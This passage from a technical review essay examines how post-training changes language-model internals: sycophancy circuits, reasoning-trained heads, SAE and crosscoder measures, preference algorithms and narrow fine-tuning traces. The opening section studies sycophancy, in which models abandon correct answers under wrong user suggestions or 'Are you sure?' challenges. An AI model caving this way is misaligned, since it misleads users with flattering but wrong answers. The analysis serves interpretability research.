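The circuit matters much less when models answer in their own words. On open trivia questions with a stated user belief, resetting the circuit's heads reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56 switches, one more than the best random set, while resetting the writers alone reversed 10 of the 56.

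Chen and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Llama, where eight of the ten heads that mattered most on multiple-choice opinion questions were also among the top ten on trivia questions. But they selected heads by a different test, and an overlap in rankings doesn't show how much of the behaviour the shared heads explain. Both results can be right if free-form answers use many of the same heads but also depend on others.

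The heads also carry correct suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a suggested answer by 90%, they removed 75% of the increase in caving caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gain from correct ones. The mechanism seems to be for using hints in general, which would help explain why pretraining produces it.

Sycophancy may develop differently in training when the user only asks "Are you sure?" and suggests no answer. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the top ten heads were the same as for suggested answers, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers under such a challenge, while every post-trained model gave up more of them than its base did. In a two-turn test by Gupta and colleagues, resetting the readers and writers reversed 75%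 of retractions in Gemma but only 44% in Llama, below the 50% they had required. Post-training may have changed more of the mechanism here than for suggested answers, but the weight copies and attention swaps did not test this behaviour.

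## Reasoning and science training: do new heads appear, and does the method matter?

The attention heads that make a chat model follow a wrong hint could already do so in the base model. Training for mathematical reasoning seems more likely to build new mechanisms, because it makes models do things their base versions rarely do, such as writing pages of working and correcting it. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the strongest case that it does. They compared circuits before and after several kinds of reasoning training and concluded that dozens of attention heads had newly emerged.

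### What counts as an emergent head

The baseline was Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised in mathematics, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues compared it with versions that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They also trained versions of their own, by SFT on written reasoning and by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL method. In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to one question, here 16, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$. Each answer then gets an advantage,

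$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.

The researchers found the circuits with EAP-IG, the edge-scoring method from the arithmetic study. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges in each model and dropped those below a threshold of 0.1. A head is "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, the 1.5B baseline's circuit had 56 heads.

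| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 |
| SFT | 34 |
| GRPO on the same problems as SFT | 19 |
| GRPO on easier word problems | 20 |

About two-thirds of the baseline's heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. Under SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most lasted to the end. Under GRPO, heads joined and left the circuit throughout training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search, in which training adds heads and drops the ones that don't help.

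The contrast between methods is less clear than it looks in the table. The SFT learning rate was 40 times the main GRPO rate, so GRPO may have added fewer heads simply because it changed the model less. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO at an even lower rate added many heads after 500 steps, and the result looked more like SFT.

### Removing the new heads

If the emergent heads are responsible for the new reasoning, removing them should impair it. The researchers set the outputs of roughly 5 to 10 emergent heads to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier mathematics competition.

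| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered every score in the smaller model, but the drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only one of that year's 30 questions. In the larger model, removing them raised the AIME 2024 score by the equivalent of four questions.

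The "baseline only" rows are a problem for the whole approach because they show that a model can evidently depend on heads that its extracted circuit leaves out. The heads in these rows are by definition missing from the distilled model's circuit, yet removing them from the 1.5B distilled model lowered its AMC score by 13 points, nearly twice the drop from removing the emergent heads.

If training had created the emergent "reasoning heads", removing them from the baseline model, before that training, should barely affect its scores. But when Park and colleagues removed them from the 1.5B baseline, its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 9.0 and its AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6. Removing heads from the baseline's own circuit lowered the scores by about as much, to 8.3 and 34.2. In the 7B baseline, removing the reasoning heads halved the AIME 2024 score, from 13.3 to 6.7, while removing the baseline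 heads raised it to 23.3. These scores are based on few questions, but they give no sign that the reasoning heads were inactive before training.

The largest drop came from removing about ten of the heads that emerged under SFT, which took every score almost to zero. The researchers describe similar collapses across training checkpoints. However, the intact scores they list are the baseline's, from before any SFT. If they removed the heads from the baseline too, those heads were already indispensable before training. Otherwise, they would have needed a control that removed random heads from the same layers. In a pilot on the 1.5B distilled model, they replaced head outputs with their averages rather than with zero. Removing either emergent or baseline heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

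### Missing from the circuit, present in the model

A fixed threshold can turn a small change into an apparently new head. Suppose a head's only important edge scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 after it. With a threshold of 0.1, the head is absent from the first circuit and present in the second, although its score has risen by only about a fifth. Park and colleagues also use a graded measure of the change in a head's importance $I$,

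$$E = \frac{I_{\text{post}} - I_{\text{pre}}}{I_{\text{post}} + I_{\text{pre}}},$$

which (leaving aside a tiny constant and a rescaling of the scores) should be 0.1 here. But they add up only the edges that pass the threshold, so $I_{\text{pre}}$ becomes 0 and $E$ becomes 1, the value for a head that came from nowhere. A head close to the threshold would also drop in and out of the circuit during training, much as heads did under GRPO.

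The prompts are a bigger problem, because they changed along with the model. For the baseline model, the researchers used the opening of one of its own answers, such as "We'll use Python to help us", and contrasted it with the opening of a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model they swapped the two openings, so its circuit came from text like "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads may be ones that either model would use on text like that.

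Two results in *Thinking Sparks!* support this suspicion. Qwen3-8B can reason at length or answer directly, depending on its chat template, and its circuit contained many more heads when it answered directly. The 7B distilled model's circuit also became more complex when the researchers left out the marker that opens its reasoning. The weights stayed the same within each comparison, so heads can "emerge" without training by the definition used here.

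*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found an extreme case of this in GPT-2 small. On a subject-verb agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports much more overlap on other tasks, with an average of 0.799 between circuits for paraphrased prompts. Search settings can matter more than wording. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Park and colleagues also used, changing two EAP-IG settings produced circuits for the later-year task with an overlap of only 0.086.

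A better comparison would run both models on both kinds of text and report the baseline scores of the heads that later emerge. The current evidence shows that reasoning training changes which heads rank highly on the text a model usually writes, which I would not call building new heads.

### An old direction with a new use

Training can change how a model uses its components even if it adds no new ones. Backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning to try another, is a good test case because base models rarely do it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

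They had the distilled model reason through 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. Then they ran the same texts through the base model. They took the average activation in its residual stream at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, and subtracted the average over the reasoning as a whole. The resulting direction $v$ comes entirely from the base model's activations.

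Adding $v$ to the distilled model's residual stream made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. This direction worked about as well as one taken from the distilled model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Since $v$ does not directly raise the logit of "wait", later layers must turn it into backtracking. Directions for other reasoning steps had much weaker effects, although random noise also had some effect.

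Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had. This could happen through rewiring. Suppose a later component responds to the stream $x$ in proportion to $w \cdot x$. If training changes $w$ so that $w \cdot v$ goes from 0 to 2, the component starts to respond to the direction $v$, although $v$ itself is unchanged. A search for new connections would find this change, but a search for new directions would not.

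The experiment doesn't quite establish a new connection, because it counts the words a model writes, and a model writes a word only if it scores higher than the alternatives. Suppose $v$ adds 3 logits to "wait" in both models, through the same later components. If "wait" trails the leading word by 2 logits in the distilled model and by 8 in the base model, only the distilled model will write it. Training would then have made "wait" more likely in general without changing the connection. Measuring the logit of "wait" in the base model with and without $v$ would distinguish the two explanations.

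The direction also only partly explains backtracking. It is active in many contexts where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Since the base model was only reading the distilled model's text, the result shows that the base model represents something that precedes backtracking, but not necessarily an intention to backtrack.

### Steering the base model towards reasoning

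In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage a base model could gain from steering alone. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next word. The base model then generated the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next words, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

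Three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B allow a comparison from the same starting point. The scores are for MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

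Across all sizes and three test sets, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. It recovered essentially none of the gap for the distilled Llama model in the backtracking study, which is consistent with the failure to make base Llama backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model *when* to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

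The first half of this conclusion is better supported. In two RL pairs, random vectors made the base model worse than no steering at all, so the particular directions matter. But the trained model chose when to steer and which category to use, so the base model wasn't reasoning unaided. The second half is based on the vectors failing to recover performance, and the researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be inadequate for distilled models. Imitation also teaches a model its teacher's style. At 32B, the distilled model's hybrid needed steering on about 23% of tokens, compared with 12% for the RL model's hybrid, and a handful of vectors may have been too few to reproduce so many differences.

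*Thinking Leakage* (2026) provides further evidence of reuse. The researchers took three models that can run with reasoning on or off and trained them to do better with it off. They then reset a "thinking" direction, derived from the base model, to its original level, which removed 42–79% of the gain in the nine checkpoints that had improved. Much of the apparent improvement came from reasoning the models could already do with reasoning on.

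### Which heads survive science training

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL preserves more of a model's circuit than SFT does, and whether this explains why RL causes less forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with a variant of GRPO.

To find a circuit, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one with the answer options swapped. They then learned a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head, and replaced the head's output with

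$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

Training adjusted the masks to make the model give the altered question's answer while selecting as few heads as possible. The selected heads form the circuit, and a head in the base model's circuit counts as retained if it is also in the trained model's circuit.

The model has 576 heads, and each circuit contains about half of them. Two unrelated circuits of this size would therefore share many heads, as the last column shows.

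| Model | Heads in circuit | Base heads retained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | – | – |
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

RL's retention is clearly above chance, but SFT's is only six points above it. Either SFT replaced almost the whole circuit, or many different sets of heads meet the search's criterion and which one it finds is somewhat arbitrary. Learning the masks twice on the unchanged base model would show which explanation is more likely, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no such test.

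"Preserves" may also be the wrong word for what RL did. The paper describes the RL run as starting from the SFT model. If that was the SFT model in the table, RL must have restored at least about 48 base heads that SFT had dropped. Heads that return so readily were probably never destroyed, and may only have fallen below the cut-off. However, the paper's plot of retention during training starts both methods at 100% of the base circuit, which is hard to reconcile with RL starting from that SFT model.

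The link to forgetting is weak. The researchers state that RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, even though it moved the model's answers further from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. They give no benchmark scores for this. They also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, but forgetting concerns other abilities, such as common sense and coding, which may depend on other heads. The heads that mattered most to the base model were no more likely to change than the rest.

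Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a cleaner comparison by training SFT and RL models from the same base on the same data. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score by similar amounts, from 40.0 to 69.2 with SFT and to 71.4 with RL. On commonsense questions, its score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 with SFT but only to 76.1 with RL.

Shi and colleagues compared the models by training crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe two models with one set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the relative lengths of these vectors show which model uses the feature more. Most features were shared with the base model under both methods, but SFT produced more specialised ones. They also found a small set of features that were more active when the RL model solved problems the base model had failed. Disabling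 these features harmed the RL model, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance, so the base model could already use them.

Crosscoders have a problem similar to the threshold problem. Their training penalises long output vectors, so if the base model uses a feature only weakly, its vector for that feature can shrink to zero, which makes the feature look new.

### How much two runs of the same training differ

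Comparisons of methods also need to allow for chance differences between training runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured these by training Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly with different random seeds. They paired sparse-autoencoder features at layer 14 with the features at layer 22 that tended to be active at the same time, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their sets of pairs.

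| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

SFT changed the model much more than reruns differed from one another, and did so again in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of DPO was borderline. The GRPO models differed from the base model no more than they differed from one another, although GRPO had improved performance on the task. This agrees with the finding that RL changes less, and with the disputed reports that it updates few weights. RL could still have made a change common to all the runs that was too small to detect against the noise. Gupta and colleagues cite Zhang et al. (2026), who report stronger activations after RL and weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO.

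Chen and colleagues then tested whether the features whose connections had moved under SFT affected the model's output. At the setting with 10,000 pairs, disabling them did on average 12 times as much damage as disabling comparable random features. But the test of whether they mattered because of the training gave the opposite of the predicted result at two of three settings, and the third failed a quality check. The researchers therefore claim only a displaced pattern of activity under SFT, "not a changed mechanism". The counts of emergent heads and the retention figures for science training have no comparable reruns, so some of the differences between methods in those studies could be due to variation between runs.

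## One fine-tuned model, several measures: why verdicts differ

Comparing reruns, as Chen and colleagues did, shows whether a measured change is larger than chance alone would produce. But the size of the change also depends on the measure. Training can seem to have barely changed a model's activations when they are compared with one measure, and to have changed a large part of them when the same model is assessed with another.

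*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) is a clear example. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Training updated all the weights and used 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern a further round of fine-tuning, not the initial fine-tuning of a base model.

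### Two cosine similarities

Chopra ran the model on the same held-out texts before and after training. For each token, let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer before training and $h'$ the stream after it. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Chopra averaged this over all tokens and texts.

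The other calculation uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for Gemma 3, and the largest had 262,144 features for a stream of 1,152 numbers. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector $b$ from the stream and computes a value $a_i$ for each feature. The feature's activation is then

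$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_i$ is a learned threshold. Chopra took the cosine similarity between the lists of feature activations before and after training. The table gives the results at the end of training for an early layer and a late one, out of 26.

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
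|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI, perhaps because that figure came from a smaller SAE. Chopra concludes that the raw activations appear stable despite a substantial change in meaning.

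A small example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose training changes a four-number stream from (10, 2, 2, 1) to (10, 2, 1, 2). The raw similarity is 108/109, or 0.991, because the large first number has not changed. Now suppose the SAE subtracts (10, 0, 0, 0) and has one feature for each of the other numbers. That leaves (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), with a similarity of 0.889. If every feature has a threshold of 1.5, the activations become (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), and the similarity drops to 0.5. Most of the fall comes from the thresholds, which turn a drop from 2 to 1 into a drop from 2 to 0.

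The two measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order of size. If training instead doubles the third number, giving (10, 2, 4, 1), the raw similarity is 0.984, lower than before. But the feature activations go from (2, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 0), with a similarity of 0.949, higher than before. Feature similarity therefore changes a lot when features cross a threshold and only a little when one doubles in strength, the kind of change Chhabra and colleagues found in GPT-2.

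### Which number bears on mechanism

Raw similarity is weak evidence about mechanism when a few large dimensions dominate it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity between randomly paired tokens from Wikipedia. In one layer of XLNet, an older language model, the average similarity was 0.981, and a single dimension out of 768 accounted for over 99% of it. Setting such dominant dimensions to zero affected the models' predictions less than their share of the similarity would suggest. Chopra gives no figure for unrelated tokens in Gemma, so it is hard to tell how high 0.960 is by comparison.

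A cosine similarity of 0.96 is also a larger change than it looks. If the two vectors have equal length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96}$, or 28%, of that length. If much of the length comes from a component that does not change, the rest must have changed by more than 28% of its own length.

The feature figure can also shift after a very small change, because a feature near its threshold can drop out, just as a head near a circuit's cut-off can. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies a related type of SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features, and reports that rewording a text without changing its meaning can make features near the cut-off drop out, especially rare ones. A feature switching on or off is therefore weak evidence that the model now processes the text differently.

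The figure also depends on which SAE is used. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same models from different random starting points. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the activation variance, and each SAE rebuilt that direction from a different set of features. Even after the researchers corrected for this, only 44–68% of all features recurred in another run. Their Gemma 2 models were the least affected, and Chopra found the same pattern with three sizes of SAE. But nobody has repeated the comparison with a second SAE of the same size, which could give a figure noticeably different from 0.557.

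Finally, Google trained the SAEs on the model as it was before Chopra's fine-tuning. Chopra is right that, since the SAE is frozen, any change in its features reflects a real change in the model, but the SAE may describe the new activations badly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. SAEs trained on the base version worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested. The steep drop at Gemma's layer 22 could therefore be partly due to the SAE fitting the fine-tuned model's activations poorly.

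To test how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning, one could add random vectors to the original activations, just long enough to lower the raw similarity to 0.960, and then recalculate the feature similarity. If it also fell to about 0.56, any disturbance of that size would produce the low figure. Chopra reports no such comparison. The paper perturbs activations only along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and it compares those directions only with one another.

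In that experiment, Chopra pushed the original activations along each direction, counted the features that switched on or off, and flagged the directions with unusually many switches. The paper concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most, with 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps the ten most frequently switched features for each flagged direction, so these counts only show that three directions were flagged at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the feature similarities in the table, safety training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

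Neither similarity shows whether a change affects the model's answers. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features. It then set the most shifted features to zero and measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Like ablating a head, this can show that accuracy depends on those features, but not that it depends on the shift.

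### Six preference algorithms, three architectures

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied three measures to six preference-training algorithms: DPO, GRPO, PPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. PPO is the older standard RL method. SimPO works like DPO but without a frozen reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad. The researchers trained LoRA versions of three models that were already instruction-tuned.

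They used probes to distinguish the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one, based on the difference between the two answers' activations. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Algorithm | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
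| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read out in all three models, while PPO and SimPO made almost no difference in any. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read out in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, so a study of SmolLM alone would have missed this effect.

Probe accuracy did not track the quality of the answers. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by another model, the original Llama got 6.33. KTO left the score almost unchanged at 6.31, despite the large gain in probe accuracy. SimPO gave the highest score, 6.62, with no gain in probe accuracy, and DPO raised the score slightly to 6.45 while probe accuracy fell. ORPO cut the score to 2.12, but its learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the low score may be weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

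The data may also explain part of KTO's lead. According to the paper, the probes for each algorithm used that algorithm's version of the preference data, and KTO has its own version. The data are less likely to explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same version and stayed at the starting level.

For the SAE comparison, the researchers picked one "anchor" feature in each original model, the one with the highest average activation, and measured it again after training. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, and KTO made its activation more variable, but it remained the most active feature on average under every algorithm. A feature that is strongly active on most text may also be unrelated to preferences. The paper gives the anchors numbers such as 15,132, although the stated dictionary has only 4,096 features, and it reports a 400% fall in a median activation,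 which is impossible for a quantity that cannot go below zero.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a new SAE on most of the trained models and concluded that preference training makes activations harder to reconstruct. In Llama, the share of variance explained fell from 93.3% to 70.5% after KTO, but most of that drop probably reflects a change of layer. The first figure comes from layer 11 and the second from layer 24, because the researchers used whichever layer had the best probe. In Qwen and SmolLM, where the layer stayed the same, the share barely changed after KTO (94.1% to 93.8%, and 94.4% to 94.5%).

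### One dictionary for two models

Applying the original model's SAE to a fine-tuned model favours the original. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ and a separate vector for each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

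The usual comparison is the tuned model's share of the feature's total vector length,

$$\rho_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests that only the tuned model uses it.

That suggestion can be wrong because the length penalty in the original type of crosscoder can shrink a weakly used vector to zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe another error, in which the crosscoder gives the tuned model its own feature for a concept but builds the same concept in the base model out of other features. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed a check of how well they also fitted the base model's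 activations. A newer method, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length, and most of its chat-only features passed the check.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affected the output. They added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to chat removed 50% of the difference in predictions, while adding the other half removed 6%. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens, which fits the experiments on wrong hints, where chat format also mattered.

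Even this better method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old feature that is now active on different text. A new feature would be evidence of something new in the model, but an old one could simply have been reused.

Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders and found that every algorithm kept most of the original features. DPO rotated many of the shared features, so their vectors pointed in different directions in the two models, and ORPO shortened many of them. PPO and SimPO changed little. KTO and ORPO shared the most features with the original models but were at opposite ends of the probe results, so the share of common features is evidently a poor guide to what happened to the information in them. Architecture mattered here too. Qwen had more new features, and SmolLM's original features were the best preserved.

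I would put little weight on the finer contrasts. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder features were dead, meaning they were never active by the end of training. The boundaries between categories are also odd. In most runs, a feature counted as belonging only to the trained model if $\rho$ was above 0.5, so its vector in the trained model had to be only slightly longer than its vector in the original. Minder and colleagues would call such a feature shared. The boundary for ORPO in Llama was 0.78, which by itself would make ORPO appear to share more features than the other algorithms.

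Any boundary between shared and model-specific features is somewhat arbitrary. In their crosscoders for SFT and RL, Shi and colleagues found that the number of features fell roughly exponentially on both sides of 0.5, with no gap to mark where "shared" ends. The amount of sharing also depends partly on the crosscoder's design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate sets of features for each model and for both before training starts.

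Standard crosscoders also tend to miss small changes. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and common features shared by both models reduce its error most. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z\big\|^2,$$

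where $z$ holds the feature activations and each $W$ holds one model's vectors. Only features outside the shared set may contribute to this term. In ten models with narrow fine-tuning, the method found directions that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them. Their procedure also steers the base model with the same direction. If the behaviour appears there too, the direction already had that effect before fine-tuning.

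### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a mark that is visible without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

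$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

When the researchers translated the differences into tokens, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text like its training data. For example, one model trained on baking answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

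GPT-5, acting as an investigator, identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models when it had these results and could send five prompts. Without the results, it did so for 39% of the models when it could send 50 prompts.

The researchers also tested whether the trace affects predictions. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. The model then predicted its fine-tuning data less well. In Qwen and Llama, it predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so keeping that subject active all the time would have helped the model fit them.

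This experiment included the kind of control that Chopra's lacks. The researchers repeated the replacement along control directions, each the difference between the activations at two random tokens. These are a better comparison than arbitrary random vectors, which the model may hardly use. The control directions mostly had little effect, except in Gemma 3 1B, the model Chopra used. There they were disruptive too, and on ordinary text the trace did about as much harm as they did. Without the control, that harm would have looked like an effect of the trace.

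Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One part pretraining text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it substantially, and with equal parts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss of learning was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma.

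A trace like this proves that training changed something, and the replacement test shows that the change affects predictions. The trace doesn't identify the computation, because the difference at a middle layer is the sum of everything earlier components now do differently. A shift of 3 units could come from one neuron that adds 3, from 30 neurons that add 0.1 each, or from heads that attend to other tokens. Averaging over thousands of texts also keeps only what they have in common. If a head now retrieves an oven temperature when someone asks about cakes, the change will hardly show in an average over unrelated web pages.

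The mixing experiment separates the trace from the learned behaviour more directly, because Qwen and Gemma largely kept their false beliefs while the trace faded. Those beliefs therefore can't have depended on most of the trace. The absence of a trace is no more informative about mechanism, since ordinary chat training left little or none even though it changes a model's behaviour far more widely.

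## Retrieval heads: preference training against a copy of the model with those heads removed

In component-targeted training, researchers choose the components in advance, so they don't have to trace them from a difference in activations. The fullest example concerns retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy facts from a long text into the answer. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) removed these heads from a copy of a model, then used DPO to train the intact model to prefer its own answers to the copy's. This method, RetMask, improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on long texts more than any control treatment did, and the heads that had been removed from the copy scored higher in the trained model. It is much less certain that the higher scores explain the improvement.

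### How a head gets its score

Wenhao Wu and colleagues, who first described retrieval heads, found them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long text about other things and asks a question that only the needle answers. A head retrieves a token if the model writes that token while the head is attending most strongly to the same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle that it retrieves, averaged over many tests:

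$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_{h,i}}{m_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, $m_i$ the number of tokens in the needle of test $i$, and $r_{h,i}$ the number of those tokens that head $h$ retrieved. A head that retrieves 3 tokens of a 10-token needle in one test and none in another has a score of 0.15 across the two tests.

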